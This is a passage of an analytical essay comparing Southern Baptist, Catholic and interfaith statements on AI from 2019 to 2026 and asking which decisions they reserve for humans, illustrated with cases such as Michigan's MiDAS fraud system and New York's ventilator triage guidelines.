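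Jonathan Bartlett, a software engineer, replied in Mind Matters' *A Critic of the Evangelical Statement on AI Misunderstands the Issues* (2019) that the statement is "very clear". He takes its point to be that moral responsibility always belongs to a human. He argues that the people who build self-driving cars are "merely making the decisions ahead of time" and stay responsible even if they leave the choice to huge amounts of data.

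Bartlett is probably right about what the signers meant. The ERLC used this car as an example and did not object to it. In an interview with Arkansas Online (2019), Moore looked ahead to grandchildren who would never need to learn to drive, and his worry was for truckers and cabdrivers. But the wording isn't "very clear", as the two senses of "responsibility" show, so Swamidass had a fair complaint. "Ahead of time" is also too strong. An engineer can decide in advance what cars should do in a certain kind of crash, but she delegates the decision to hit a particular man on a particular street. Bartlett himself writes of programmers "delegating decision-making" to data.

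### Suspects and targets

The signers accept AI for "policing, intelligence, surveillance, investigation" in Article 9, though the ERLC's version breaks off partway through the affirmation. According to Arkansas Online, they also warn against using AI to suppress free expression and other basic rights. A separate Christianity Today article that week gave part of the motive, describing governments such as China's using AI to diminish the dignity of minorities.

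The quoted limits mostly concern what the police are trying to do. Suppose a camera system matches a shoplifter's face to the wrong man, and officers arrest him without comparing the two photographs. The denial gives him little protection, because nobody sought to harm an innocent person. The word "depersonalize" comes closest to covering his case, since the officers treated him as a match rather than a person, but it would apply only if they had sought to depersonalize him.

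In Article 10, the signers go a step beyond Article 3 by denying that AI can receive "agency", which means acting as well as taking the blame. However, the word "can" makes this a claim about what is possible rather than what is permitted. If nobody can delegate agency in war, a commander who releases a swarm of drones remains the agent of whatever the drones do, but the denial alone doesn't forbid her to release them.

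Arkansas Online also quotes a more practical rule. When AI conducts or substantially enables lethal action, the people using it "must employ human oversight or review". After an ellipsis in the newspaper's quotation, the signers add that human agents bear "full moral responsibility" for what the system does.

But the signers assume that AI may conduct lethal action, and they accept either oversight or review. An officer who watches twelve drones on a screen and can call any of them off provides oversight, even if the drones pick every target. Pope Francis's rule that no machine should ever choose to take a human life would forbid this. A review could in theory take place after the strike, though the signers probably meant a check beforehand.

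The Gospel Coalition's *Why Christians Should Lead the Ban on Killer Robots* cites the same clause to support a ban on autonomous weapons. It argues that just war requires soldiers to tell combatants from civilians, that God gave people a moral sense for doing so, and that algorithms cannot have one. This may be a good case for a ban, but the clause alone is not enough to justify one. The Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons, which the article quotes, covers those that select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator", so such a weapon can still have an operator who watches and never steps in.

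Andrew Walker, the ERLC's director of research in 2019, took a stricter position in *Machines Should Not Decide Who Dies in War* (National Review, 2026). He lets AI identify targets but wants a human being to authorize deadly force, and he calls the move from "assistance" to "authorization" a "tectonic moral shift". Under his rule, the officer with twelve drones would have to approve each strike. One of Walker's reasons is that killing ought to weigh on whoever does it, and a machine feels nothing. That reason would still apply if drones became better than soldiers at sparing civilians. Walker wrote in his own name, as a professor at a Southern Baptist seminary, so the article shows how one evangelical ethicist would tighten the 2019 clause, not what its signers agreed to.

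### Friendlier critics

David Brenner complained that the statement was weaker on practical problems than on theology. His complaint applies to the arrest, because a police chief could accept all the quoted wording of Article 9 and still not know whether an officer must check a match. Michael Paulus of Seattle Pacific University told Christianity Today that he wished the text were more diverse, "theologically as well as technologically". Christopher Benek, a Presbyterian pastor, told The Christian Post that the statement lacked input from technologists, although Word&Way reports that Thacker had help from experts in technology, law and medicine.

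Tripp Parker of Amazon, who reviewed the statement before publication and signed it, praised it for "staying in its lane". He also wanted a more positive vision of what AI could do, and found the statement "anemic" on how sin affects the people developing AI. If sinful people set the rule for a self-driving car, a carmaker may protect its customers by endangering pedestrians, and the software will repeat that choice in a million cars. But human drivers are sinners too, and the signers hoped AI could help "identify and eliminate bias inherent in human decision-making". Parker's point is therefore a better argument for having somebody outside the company check the rule than for having a person decide each case.

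Thacker answered the critics together nine months later, writing for the ERLC. He said that most of the criticism concerned issues the drafters had left out to keep the document concise, and that they had wanted it to be "more timeless" than tied to one moment. His defense of the text's narrow theology is a reasonable reply to Paulus, but none of this answers Swamidass's objection, because a timeless principle can still be ambiguous.

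### Later Southern Baptist texts

The 2023 resolution partly addresses Parker's complaint. In it, the messengers of the Southern Baptist Convention stated that the Fall, humanity's first turning from God, has damaged everything, including the development and use of AI. They kept the 2019 position that "we alone, as distinct moral agents created by God" bear responsibility. They expected AI to perform more and more "tasks once reserved for humanity" and did not ask that people take any of those tasks back. They called on leaders in government and industry to use AI with "the utmost care and discernment" but named no decision that a person must make.

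Richard Land, who led the ERLC from 1988 to 2013, wrote in The Christian Post (2023) that such resolutions are "a serious indicator" of where Southern Baptists agree. If so, they had agreed by 2023 on who is morally responsible for AI, but not on which decisions AI should not be allowed to make.

The ERLC has given Article 3 little attention in its political work. Its 2026 agenda, according to Arkansas Baptist's *ERLC issues 2026 public policy agenda*, includes support for shaping AI in ways that emphasize human dignity. In a policy brief with almost the same heading, the ERLC quotes the 2019 and 2023 texts on dignity but omits the passage on accountability, so readers of the brief would not learn who Southern Baptists think should answer for a machine's mistakes.

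Southern Baptists limit AI most firmly in the work of ministers. The ERLC's 2025 guide for churches, as quoted in Christianity Daily's *ERLC Issues Caution Against Reliance on AI in Sermon Preparation*, lets AI help a pastor prepare a sermon but never "replace or substitute for" the calling to preach. In April 2026 Lifeway, the Convention's publishing house, brought together pastors, professors and representatives of Southern Baptist agencies to write a fuller document. Waggoner (2026) reports in *Lifeway, SBC leaders respond to research findings with AI in Christian ministry* that Thacker was again the main drafter.

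Lifeway's *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026) says that AI should "never replace counseling, personal discipleship, and mentoring". It calls it "an abdication of the responsibility God has bestowed" on a minister if he outsources his work or relies too heavily on these tools.

"Responsibility" here means a duty to carry out, as when a treasurer is responsible for the accounts. If a pastor lets a chatbot counsel a grieving widow and promises to answer for whatever it tells her, he accepts the blame, which might satisfy Article 3, but he has still failed to do the job himself. The statement's reason is that these systems are impersonal however well they imitate a person, so a better chatbot would not remove the objection. That reason could perhaps extend to the work of a nurse or a teacher, but it applies much less to a bank's loan refusals.

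The Southern Baptist statement also tells ministers to "verify all information gathered from AI", which would stop a pastor from passing on unchecked output. It describes ministers as responsible "before God and others". The words "and others" matter in practice because a congregation can question its minister the following Sunday.

The latest of these texts is a resolution on AI from Alabama's Baptist state convention. *Pastoral support, AI concerns among 4 resolutions* (The Alabama Baptist, 2026) reports that messengers adopted it without changes at their meeting of November 17 and 18. *‘No machine bears the image of God’* (Yaffee, 2026) quotes its definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that generates "content, predictions, recommendations, decisions, or actions" that influence the world. This is close to the OECD's definition, so the messengers were probably not making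 a theological point, but they still accepted wording that lists decisions among the things a machine produces.

The messengers also warn against trusting AI as a replacement for "human wisdom, relationships, and responsibility". They ask officials and developers to make sure that AI doesn't advance faster than people can "understand, test, and govern" it. A Baptist banker could test her software every month and answer for every loan it refuses, but let it send the refusals without reading them. She would have kept the responsibility, but she might find it harder to explain how human wisdom had entered into the decisions.

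## What religious leaders signed together from 2023 to 2026

Southern Baptists and Catholics each wrote most of their statements within their own tradition. Since 2023, leaders of several religions have also backed shared texts on AI, usually at conferences that included speeches. The speeches were often stricter than the texts, and the two are easy to confuse when quoting.

### A signing and a speech in January 2023

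On January 10, 2023, Jewish and Muslim leaders signed the Rome Call at the Vatican. USCCB's *North Star*, a news report carried by the US Catholic bishops' conference, names two new signatories: Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz, a member of the council of Israel's Chief Rabbinate, and Sheikh al Mahfoudh bin Bayyah, secretary general of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, a Muslim-led organization. They signed the 2020 text, which calls for responsibility but doesn't reserve any decision for humans. In the RenAIssance Foundation's *AI Ethics* (2023), Paglia called this a joint signature "by the three Abrahamic religions". That is an overstatement, because neither Judaism nor Islam has an office that can sign for all its believers.

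In an address that day, after the leaders had signed, Pope Francis rejected leaving asylum decisions to an algorithm. Francis (2023), in *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Rome Call" Meeting*, said it was "not acceptable" to entrust "the decision about someone's life and future" to one. He had just warned against discriminatory uses of AI that hurt "the most fragile and excluded". A fair algorithm would resolve that concern, but Francis made no exception for one, so he seems to have wanted a person to decide in any case.

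He did not describe what that person must do. Suppose software sorts asylum claims into a fast track and a slow one, and officials refuse 95% of the claims on the fast track. An official signs every refusal, but if the software put a family on the fast track by mistake, there may be little chance that anyone notices. Francis may have had such cases in mind, since he also described AI tools as "even compelling in human decision-making".

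The second joint text from that day was a declaration, which the RenAIssance Foundation's *The Abrahamic commitment to the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2023) lists separately from the pope's speech. Sankibayeva (2023), in *AI Ethics*, reports that the declaration urged developers to follow six principles, which match the Rome Call's. She also reports that the participants agreed that algorithms should not be "the ultimate decision-maker", and that all the speakers supported what Francis said about asylum. If so, they agreed on a firmer limit in conversation than the one they signed.

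Weisz and Hamza Yusuf, president of the Muslim Zaytuna College in California, might have disagreed about the reason for a ban. Weisz spoke of human beings as made in God's image, while Yusuf cited a principle of Islamic law that requires people to consider the consequences of their actions beforehand. The two men could easily have supported the same ban in 2023, but a ban based only on consequences could lapse once algorithms became more accurate than officials.

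### Three texts in Hiroshima

Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, signed the Rome Call in April 2024, according to Light of Truth's *Archbishop of Canterbury Justin Welby endorses Rome call for AI ethics*. A larger signing followed on July 10 in Hiroshima's Peace Memorial Park. The Vatican's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) reports sixteen new signatories and eleven religions, including Buddhism, Hinduism, Zoroastrianism and the Bahá'í faith.

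The Vatican's release also notes that 85% of people identify with a religious tradition and concludes that the Rome Call now represents "most people on the planet". This overstates its support, because the followers of the leaders who signed have not themselves agreed to the document, and some may never have heard of it.

The meeting produced three texts, but only the Rome Call had a signing ceremony. Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) prints the Rome Call with its six principles unchanged from 2020, followed by the shorter version from the website. The signatories therefore reserved no more decisions for humans than Microsoft and IBM had when they signed in 2020.

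The second text, Religions for Peace Japan's *Hiroshima Addendum*, applies the six principles to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or video. It doesn't reserve any decision for humans either. Under "accountability", the website version of the Call asks that someone answer for what a machine does, whereas the Addendum asks for a reliable way to trace where digital content came from. The Addendum also asks developers, suppliers and users to be responsible, but only in general terms.

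Suppose a hospital's chatbot writes to tell a patient that she does not qualify for an operation. Under the Addendum, the hospital should make it obvious that a machine wrote the letter, but she still wouldn't know whether any doctor had considered her case. The drafters were worried mainly about fake news and elections, so they probably weren't thinking of letters like hers.

The third text deals with war. The meeting's four organizers presented it on the second day. They were Religions for Peace Japan, the Pontifical Academy for Life, the interfaith commission of Israel's Chief Rabbinate, and the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace. RNS's *In Hiroshima, the Vatican joined religious leaders to change the narrative* (2024) says Benanti presented it, but the Vatican credits him with the Addendum, so the reporter may have mixed up the two texts.

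Religions for Peace Japan's *Hiroshima Appeal* objects that autonomous weapons allow attacks "without the intervention of human judgment", and infers that such attacks lack satisfactory moral criteria. This does not quite follow, because officers could write criteria into a drone in advance, such as a rule never to fire on an ambulance. But no person would judge whether the rule fits the case, for instance when soldiers have stolen the ambulance and filled it with explosives.

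The organizers also see "a real danger" that governments will leave the use of nuclear weapons to AI, without human involvement. They ask the international community to deal with this quickly. Their objection naturally suggests that a human being must make the decision, but they never say so, and their demands go further. They want the world to abolish nuclear weapons, which would remove the launch decision altogether. They also want it to avoid using AI "to harm or destroy life". Keeping a human in charge of each strike would not satisfy them, because an officer who carefully approves every target that software proposes is still using AI to kill.

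The signatories base these demands on the Golden Rule, which a Shinto priest and a rabbi can share: people should not do to others what they would not want done to themselves. The rule supports the demand for peace better than the demand for human judgment, because a villager near a battlefield might well prefer an accurate machine to an exhausted nineteen-year-old soldier.

Francis was again stricter than the text the leaders signed. *Safeguarding human dignity in this new era of machines* (Francis, 2024), a message that Paglia read aloud at the meeting where they signed the Rome Call, repeated two rules from Francis's G7 speech, that decisions must always be left to people and that no machine should choose to kill. It also repeated that human dignity depends on "proper human control" over the choices AI programs make. The Rome Call still included none of these points.

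### What "human control" means in the 2025 joint statement

Christian and Jewish leaders, scholars and advocates signed a new text at a summit in Rome in October 2025. The American Security Foundation sponsored the summit and brought together about 40 people. Deseret News' *Would your favorite AI tool get an F in faith* (2025) dates the signing to October 22, while Christian Daily dates it to October 23. The signers included Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, Johnnie Moore of the Congress of Christian Leaders and Rabbi David Bashevkin of 18Forty.

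The signers cite the 2020 Rome Call for AI Ethics, but their document is a separate statement with its own five principles: accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity and the common good. In its summary, the National Association of Evangelicals confusingly calls this document the Rome Call for AI Ethics too.

EPPC (2025), a think tank whose president signed, quotes a sentence in which the signers say that companies, governments and people of faith must ensure that AI remains "secure, safe, ethical, and under human control". A library abstract of the Rome Summit on AI Ethics' *Joint Statement on AI Ethics* (2025) uses the phrase "responsible human control", but the word "responsible" doesn't clarify who controls what.

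"Human control" could mean that humanity as a whole keeps power over AI, that institutions can check and correct their systems, or that a person decides each case. The published passages mostly support the first meaning. The signers want nobody to build superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks) until there is agreement that it is safe, "controllable" and wanted by the public. They add that AI can serve humanity only by "remaining a tool". They also call for independent evaluation of AI systems, which fits the second meaning.

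Even the bank with no loan officer controls its credit model in both of these senses, because it can check the model and switch it off. The statement's signers come closer to individual cases when they complain that "authoritative AI systems are subordinating human judgment and agency". This describes the loan officer who signs whatever the system recommends, because the officer still has the authority but has stopped using it. The signers also object that systems built for efficiency miss nuances in complex questions. A rule based on these complaints might have required officers to review cases properly, but the quoted passages contain no such rule.

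Kristine Torjesen of BioLogos, a Christian organization concerned with faith and science, went further in her own article about the summit. She wanted countries to ban the use of AI "to autonomously wage war". This was her explanation of why the subject matters, and it doesn't bind the other signers.

The group's later work has focused more on how well AI describes religion than on who makes decisions. Computer scientists at Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities are to build a tool that grades how accurately AI programs reflect faith. A chatbot could score well for its account of Judaism even if a landlord used it to turn away tenants. According to the National Association of Evangelicals' *Athens Summit Moves AI Ethics From Principles to Action*, a second summit in May 2026 reaffirmed the joint statement and launched a project called Moral Compass, which will train leaders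 and develop ways to measure AI systems against religious and ethical values.

### A stricter appeal by experts

A month before the 2025 signing, a different group met at the Vatican and produced a much more specific text, *Fraternity in the age of AI*. In it, experts of various nations and faiths appeal to Pope Leo and other leaders. The drafters included Benanti and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to LeggeZero's *Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)* (2025). They were not writing as religious leaders, so their appeal belongs here only as a comparison.

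The appeal says that AI must be "a tool, not an authority" and that "over-delegating decisions" is morally unacceptable and should be illegal. It also says AI must never make life-or-death decisions, including in war, border control, healthcare and the courts. The 2025 signers could have borrowed this list, since the appeal was already public.

LeggeZero, the newsletter of one of the drafters, takes the clause to mean that an algorithm may not decide the outcome of a trial or a patient's treatment on its own. That reading is broader than the wording, because a trial over a garden fence or treatment for a sprained ankle need not put anyone's life at stake. The ban on "over-delegating" might cover such cases, but it must allow some delegation, and the drafters don't say how much is too much.

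### Choosing whether to delegate

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, released in March 2026, has a far more mixed group of supporters. Its website lists about forty endorsing organizations, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the Progressive Democrats of America and the Institute for Family Studies. Religious endorsers include Moore's Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association.

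The declaration says that humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions" to AI and should be able to override it. It explains what control consists of more clearly than the 2025 statement does. But it also treats delegation as a legitimate choice, so a person need not decide each case after delegating.

The word "humans" doesn't specify which people. If a hospital's board votes to let software schedule operations, humans have chosen to delegate, but nobody asked the patient whose operation moves from March to September. A power to override the software would help her if she could use it, or if someone at the hospital noticed that September was too late, but otherwise the board has all the control.

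Endorsing this text did not commit religious bodies to accepting automated scheduling or loan refusals. A Christian organization might endorse people's right to choose whether to delegate decisions to machines and still argue that they should almost never do so. But the text does not say that some decisions must never go to a machine, so an endorser who believed this would have to say so in another text.

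### The decision to launch a nuclear weapon

The July 2026 Rome Declaration does reserve a decision. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) gives its full title. Participants adopted it after three days at Castel Gandolfo, the papal estate outside Rome. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, counts more than 200 participants, including Nobel laureates, experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and religious leaders from several faiths. The Domus Communis Foundation, whose president is Cardinal Silvano Maria Tomasi, organized the meeting, according to Catholic University's *Professor Helps Draft Global Declaration on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026). Religious leaders helped adopt the declaration, but they were a minority of the participants.

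The decision reserved for humans is narrow. In the version published in The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), an automated system "should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon". The word "final" leaves room for software to detect an attack, estimate its size and recommend a response. The participants also ask for a treaty against "reckless" integration of AI into nuclear command, which implies some integration would be acceptable.

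A president who has the final decision may have very little time to make it. Suppose enemy missiles would land 25 minutes after launch. If officers need ten minutes to confirm the attack and five to carry out an order, the president has ten minutes to think. Software that confirmed the attack in two minutes would give her 18. But if the enemy's software cut the warning time to 15 minutes, she would have only eight. She would still make the final decision, but with so little time she may just follow a confident recommendation on the screen.

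The participants warn that AI in nuclear systems leaves little time for human judgment, or even replaces it. They call on nuclear-armed states to "extend decision time" and to stop planning to launch as soon as a warning arrives. The other shared texts do less to make a human decision more than a formality.

The participants also say that nobody should set AI to improve itself without human help unless they have the means to monitor such systems and "if needed, to halt" them. Under this rule, the individual steps are still left to the machine.

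The declaration does not mention autonomous weapons that carry conventional explosives, although these came up at the assembly. IPS's *From Castel Gandolfo to Campidoglio* (2026) reports that Agnès Callamard, the secretary general of Amnesty International, called it "repugnant" that machines could decide to kill. She added that reliance on automated systems changes how armies fight even when a human officially makes the final decision. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) reports that Cardinal Baldassare Reina insisted that questions of life and death in general stay under meaningful human control. As in 2023 and 2024, the discussion at the meeting was broader than the agreed text.

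### A covenant without a text

The Faith-AI Covenant is a series of meetings, not a finished agreement. The Geneva-based Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities held the first in New York in spring 2026, with representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, and Hindu, Sikh, Bahá'í, Greek Orthodox and Latter-day Saint groups. Joanna Shields, a former technology executive who is helping to run the effort, told AP that the goal was an eventual "set of norms or principles" for companies to follow (*Religion Emerges as Unlikely Guide in Push for Ethical AI*, 2026). *Plans for global roundtables focus on moral boundaries of AI, developing covenant* lists seven cities for the discussions.

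The third meeting took place in Nairobi on October 13. The participants talked about children, radicalization and African languages. Christian Daily International's *African faith leaders discuss AI safety and ethics at Nairobi roundtable*, published nine days later, still describes the covenant as an initiative "seeking" to establish principles and doesn't mention an agreed text. So by late October the covenant had apparently not reserved any decisions for humans, though only because its organizers had not finished it.

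Rabbi Diana Gerson, who attended the New York meeting, gave AP one reason this is hard: "Religious communities see priorities differently." For example, a Sikh group worried about surveillance and a church worried about teenagers may each agree with every sentence the other proposes and still want very different documents.

### Whether wider agreement meant weaker limits

A text may lose its limits as more religions join, because each can remove what it dislikes. Andrea Ciucci, a priest who helped coordinate the Hiroshima meeting, told RNS that if religions sat down to discuss theology, "we will never get out of it alive". He said they could all sit at the table to do something for humanity. Setting theology aside makes it harder to include a limit that depends on a doctrine of the soul or of God's judgment.

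| Text | Who stood behind it | Limits on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Rome Call, signings of 2023 and 2024 | Leaders from many religions, with Microsoft and IBM present | Reserves none |
| Hiroshima Addendum | Presented by a Catholic priest at a meeting of eleven religions | Reserves none |
| Hiroshima Appeal | Catholic, Jewish, Muslim and Japanese interfaith organizers | Objects to attacks without human judgment and to nuclear use left to AI |
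| Joint statement, 2025 | Christians and Jews | "Human control" of AI in general |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration | Unions, campaign groups and some religious bodies | People choose whether to delegate, and can override |
| Rome Declaration, 2026 | Laureates, AI experts and religious leaders | A machine never makes the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon |

The papal speeches are the best evidence that seeking broad agreement weakened the limits on what AI may decide. Francis told the 2023 group that an algorithm must not decide an asylum claim, and he told the Hiroshima group that decisions must always be left to people. Both groups had gathered to support a text that contains neither limit. The shared texts also have no rule as firm as the one in *Antiqua et Nova* that medical staff should never delegate treatment decisions to AI.

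But the Rome Call didn't reserve any decisions for humans in 2020 either, when its only religious signatory was a Catholic archbishop, so the rabbis, imams and Buddhists who signed later can't have weakened such a limit. They could have asked for one, but rewriting the Call would have meant going back to every company and government that had already signed.

The table doesn't show a steady decline either. Christians and Jews share a scripture and a belief that God made people in his image, yet their 2025 statement is vaguer about particular decisions than the Appeal that Buddhists and Muslims joined. The Rome Declaration says "never", even though its signatories are one of the most varied groups. Half a dozen texts with different purposes can't establish causes, but the size of the group seems to matter less than the subject of the text.

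Broader groups set narrower limits on AI, but it is less clear that they set weaker ones. When the broadest groups objected to a machine making a particular decision, it was the decision to kill. People can reach that objection from the Golden Rule, the image of God or fear of nuclear war. Agreement is harder on loans, jobs and asylum claims, because a group that agrees on human dignity may still disagree about whether a fair algorithm violates it.

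Religions for Peace, an international network of religious leaders, concedes in *Marrying Wisdom to Action* (2026) that a uniform set of AI guidelines is "elusive", mainly because concerns vary with local values and traditions. The network nevertheless plans a unified multifaith position on one subject, AI-enabled weapons and human agency in warfare.

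## Whether any document allows a binding output

No document plainly says that software may settle a person's case by itself, though two come close. The Pro-Human AI Declaration treats delegating decisions as a choice people may make. The evangelical signers of 2019 require oversight or review of AI that carries out a lethal strike, which assumes that AI may carry one out. In the other documents, readers have to infer permission from what the drafters wrote about responsibility or from what they left out.

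### From responsibility to permission

If the Vatican's 2025 note holds a bank director responsible for the power she has delegated, it doesn't follow that she was allowed to delegate it. A man who hires someone to burn down his neighbor's barn is responsible for the fire, even though nobody gave him permission to hire anyone for it.

Responsibility alone also doesn't justify a ban on binding outputs, because people are responsible for what they delegate whether or not they were right to delegate it. A woman who hires a roofer may have to answer for a tile that falls on a passer-by, but that doesn't mean she should have fixed the roof herself.

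The best argument from responsibility alone for banning binding outputs rules out only those that nobody could reconstruct or explain. It starts from the idea that answering for something means being able to give reasons for it. If nobody considered an applicant's case, perhaps nobody can say why she in particular was refused. The Vatican departments ask for accountability "at each stage of the decision-making process", which surely includes the moment when a refusal takes effect. But a manager with good records can answer for that stage afterwards, by finding the figure that caused the refusal, explaining it and correcting it if it is wrong, so the argument doesn't require anyone to have decided the case beforehand.

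The texts give a further reason against binding outputs in only a few kinds of case. In medicine, the reason is the duty that doctors and nurses owe their patients, and in war it is the moral judgment that killing requires. On ministry, Lifeway's 2026 statement says God gave ministers their work personally. Pope Leo XIV argues that people excluded from jobs, credit or public services are owed an appeal and somebody who answers for the exclusion. His argument supports conditions on automated decisions better than it supports a ban.

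In the address published by the Vatican (2023), Pope Francis mentions asylum seekers as an "example", so his remark evidently applies to a larger class of decisions, those about "someone's life and future". Just before this, he says that the treatment of "the last and least" shows how much people value all human life. Decisions about a family's eviction or a disabled man's benefits could easily belong to the same class, but Francis gives the class only one sentence and doesn't define its limits.

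The Rome Call offers no further ground, so nothing in it turns responsibility into a ban.

### Whether silence is permission

These texts don't forbid a binding output merely by failing to mention it, or Christians would have to give up spam filters and traffic lights. The Vatican departments even praise some uses of AI that could hardly work without binding outputs. They hope AI will "optimize energy usage", for example, which can mean turning down an office's heating at night without waiting for someone to approve it. The old maxim in Catholic moral theology that a doubtful law does not bind also supports this reading.

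The note's wording gives some support to this view. The departments wrote "never" about delegating treatment decisions but, twenty paragraphs later, "cautious" about delegating judgments based on people's data. They probably meant the second as a milder restriction than a ban.

The case against reading silence as permission is that the departments expected to learn more, so they can't have approved in advance everything they left out. In paragraph 110 they call it "crucial" to evaluate individual applications of AI in particular contexts. They add that the effects may be unpredictable at first and that people should respond as those effects become clearer.

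We can infer less from the Rome Call's silence because so many different organizations had to agree on the text. The Vatican announced in 2024 that the Hiroshima Addendum would become an integral part of the Call, but the Addendum doesn't reserve any decision for humans either. This second omission makes a simple oversight less likely, though the need for agreement could explain both.

Jason Thacker, who led the work on the evangelical statement, himself made an argument from silence at its launch. According to Strode, he said that "nowhere in scripture" is a tool condemned as evil, and that making such tools is good if people use them to glorify God and love their neighbor. Thacker thus accepts the tool because the Bible does not condemn it, but still expects each use to be justified.

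That seems the right way to treat the documents as well. Where they don't address a decision, the banker or the hospital director breaks no rule by making it, but she can't cite the text in her defense.

### A brake and a blocked payment

Automatic emergency braking is a clear example of a binding output. The car detects a stopped truck, estimates that the driver won't stop in time, and brakes without the driver's approval. In 2024 the US road safety agency estimated that requiring the system in new cars would save at least 360 lives a year.

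None of the documents mentions automatic emergency braking, but it seems safe to infer that they would allow it. According to Word&Way, the 2019 signers want people to develop technology that relieves suffering. The brake does what nearly every driver would want, and it involves no judgment of a person. The Vatican departments ask that algorithms be "robust enough to handle inconsistencies". They were writing about systems that help people decide, but the condition also suits a brake, since a car that stops suddenly for a shadow may cause a crash behind it.

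A bank's block on a suspicious payment is a little harder case. A thief can move stolen money in seconds, so a block that waited for an employee would often come too late. The block is also provisional, since a customer whose $900 payment is stopped can usually confirm it by text message and have it go through within minutes. But if the software stops a small builder's payroll on Friday afternoon and nobody answers the phone until Monday, twelve families go without their wages for the weekend.

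Leo's list of jobs, credit, public services and reputations doesn't include payments, but by analogy he would presumably accept the block if the builder can reach somebody with the power to lift it. The Vatican departments worry about turning finance over "entirely" to digital technology, because people would lose solutions they now reach by talking to one another. They fear a world of procedures with "only the appearance of nearness", which fairly describes the chatbot the builder reaches on Friday.

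The bank might reply that its customers agreed to automatic blocks when they opened their accounts. European law accepts explicit consent as one basis for automated decisions. The evangelical signers are more demanding, at least about personal data. In Article 8, as Christianity Today quotes it, they deny that even informed consent is the only ethical standard a company has to meet. They were not writing about blocked payments, but they would be unlikely to accept the account terms as a complete answer.

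### A benefit stopped by software

Michigan tried something close to the welfare case. In October 2013 its unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a $47 million system that searched for fraud by comparing claimants' reports with their employers'. When the reports differed, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that people had stopped checking once they found work. If no reply came within ten days, the software recorded fraud. The claimant then lost any remaining benefits and had to repay the money, with interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount.

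Some of the disagreements arose because the software could average a worker's earnings over a whole quarter. A woman who earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost her job would average about $462 a week. If she truthfully reported earning nothing in week nine, the software would count $462 as unreported earnings.

In *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Charette (2018) reports the results of the state's review of fraud findings up to August 2015. The software had made 40,195 of the findings alone, and 85% were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589, of which 44% were wrong, for a total of about 44,000 false findings. In 2015 the agency stopped letting the software make findings alone, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by claimants.

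Claimants had 30 days to appeal after their benefits were stopped, but a man who never saw the notice had no real chance to do so. Even a successful appeal could leave a claimant without benefits while it was pending. Someone on Michigan's maximum of $362 a week who won after ten weeks would have been $3,620 short in the meantime.

The Rome Call condemns the Michigan system mainly for being unreliable. In a passage on lifelong learning, the Pontifical Academy for Life and its partners also ask that elderly people keep access to offline services, which is relevant to a notice that appears only online. An accurate system with no appeal would meet all six of the Rome Call's principles if the agency explained its findings and someone was accountable for them.

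The 2019 signers oppose using data to harm the weak, according to Word&Way, but they don't discuss government benefits. Michigan's officials could have replied that they were trying to catch cheats, and that honest workers pay for fraud.

The Catholic texts are tougher on software that stops a benefit without appeal. The Vatican departments welcome AI that helps organizations "identify those in need", which is closer to starting a benefit than to ending one. They also object to algorithms that shut out compassion and forgiveness, as software does when it ends a family's income and gives them no way to reach a person. Leo goes further, since his list includes public services and his main complaint is exclusion without appeal. Neither text explicitly bans software from stopping a benefit without appeal, but it is hard to see how a Catholic official could read them and design such a system.

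If there is a working appeal, Leo would probably accept the automatic stop, though not on the strict reading of "fully".

### A score that settles who gets a ventilator

New York made a plan for the ventilator case but never used it. In 2015 the state's Task Force on Life and the Law published *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* for a severe influenza pandemic. Hospitals would score how badly each patient's organs were failing, from 0 to 4 for each of six organ systems, for a total of up to 24. A patient who scored above 11 would get no ventilator while patients with better chances were waiting. If too many patients had the same rank, the hospital would choose among them at random. Staff would score everyone again after 48 and 120 hours and could take a ventilator away from a patient who wasn't improving.

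A triage officer or committee, not the doctor treating the patient, would assign the rank. A person would therefore be involved in allocating ventilators, though the job as described was mostly to apply the score.

New York did not activate its ventilator triage guidelines even in the spring of 2020. Wunsch and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators*, tested them on records from 40,439 American intensive care admissions in which the patient had been on a ventilator. The guidelines would have put about 3,600 admissions (8.9%) in the lowest-priority group, yet 38.6% of that group had left the hospital alive. A rival scheme would have put 4.3% in its lowest group, and both schemes placed only 655 admissions there.

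Two groups of sensible people, both trying to save lives, would mostly have turned away different patients, which shows how much depends on the choice of rule. It doesn't show that New York's rule was bad. In a real shortage, each ventilator withheld from the lowest group would have gone to somebody else, probably with a better chance of surviving.

If a hospital let software assign ventilators with no triage officer involved, it would break the rule in the Vatican note *Antiqua et Nova* that treatment decisions must never be delegated to AI. The note doesn't mention ventilators, but it would be strange to deny that withholding one is a treatment decision. The reason given for the rule fits this case less well, because it rests on what professionals owe to the people "entrusted to their care". The doctor at the bedside owes the most to her own patient, so she is the wrong person to choose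 between him and a stranger. New York gave the choice to someone else for roughly this reason. *Antiqua et Nova* requires a human to decide but doesn't specify which one, so a triage officer would satisfy the rule.

Article 4 of the evangelical statement, on medicine, holds that utilitarian ways of distributing healthcare should not override the dignity of human life. That limits the rule a hospital may adopt but leaves open who applies it. The Rome Call says AI should have at heart both "the good of humankind" and "the good of every human being". A score that maximizes survivors serves humankind fairly well, but the Call does not address whether it serves the good of a patient who is denied treatment because of his score.

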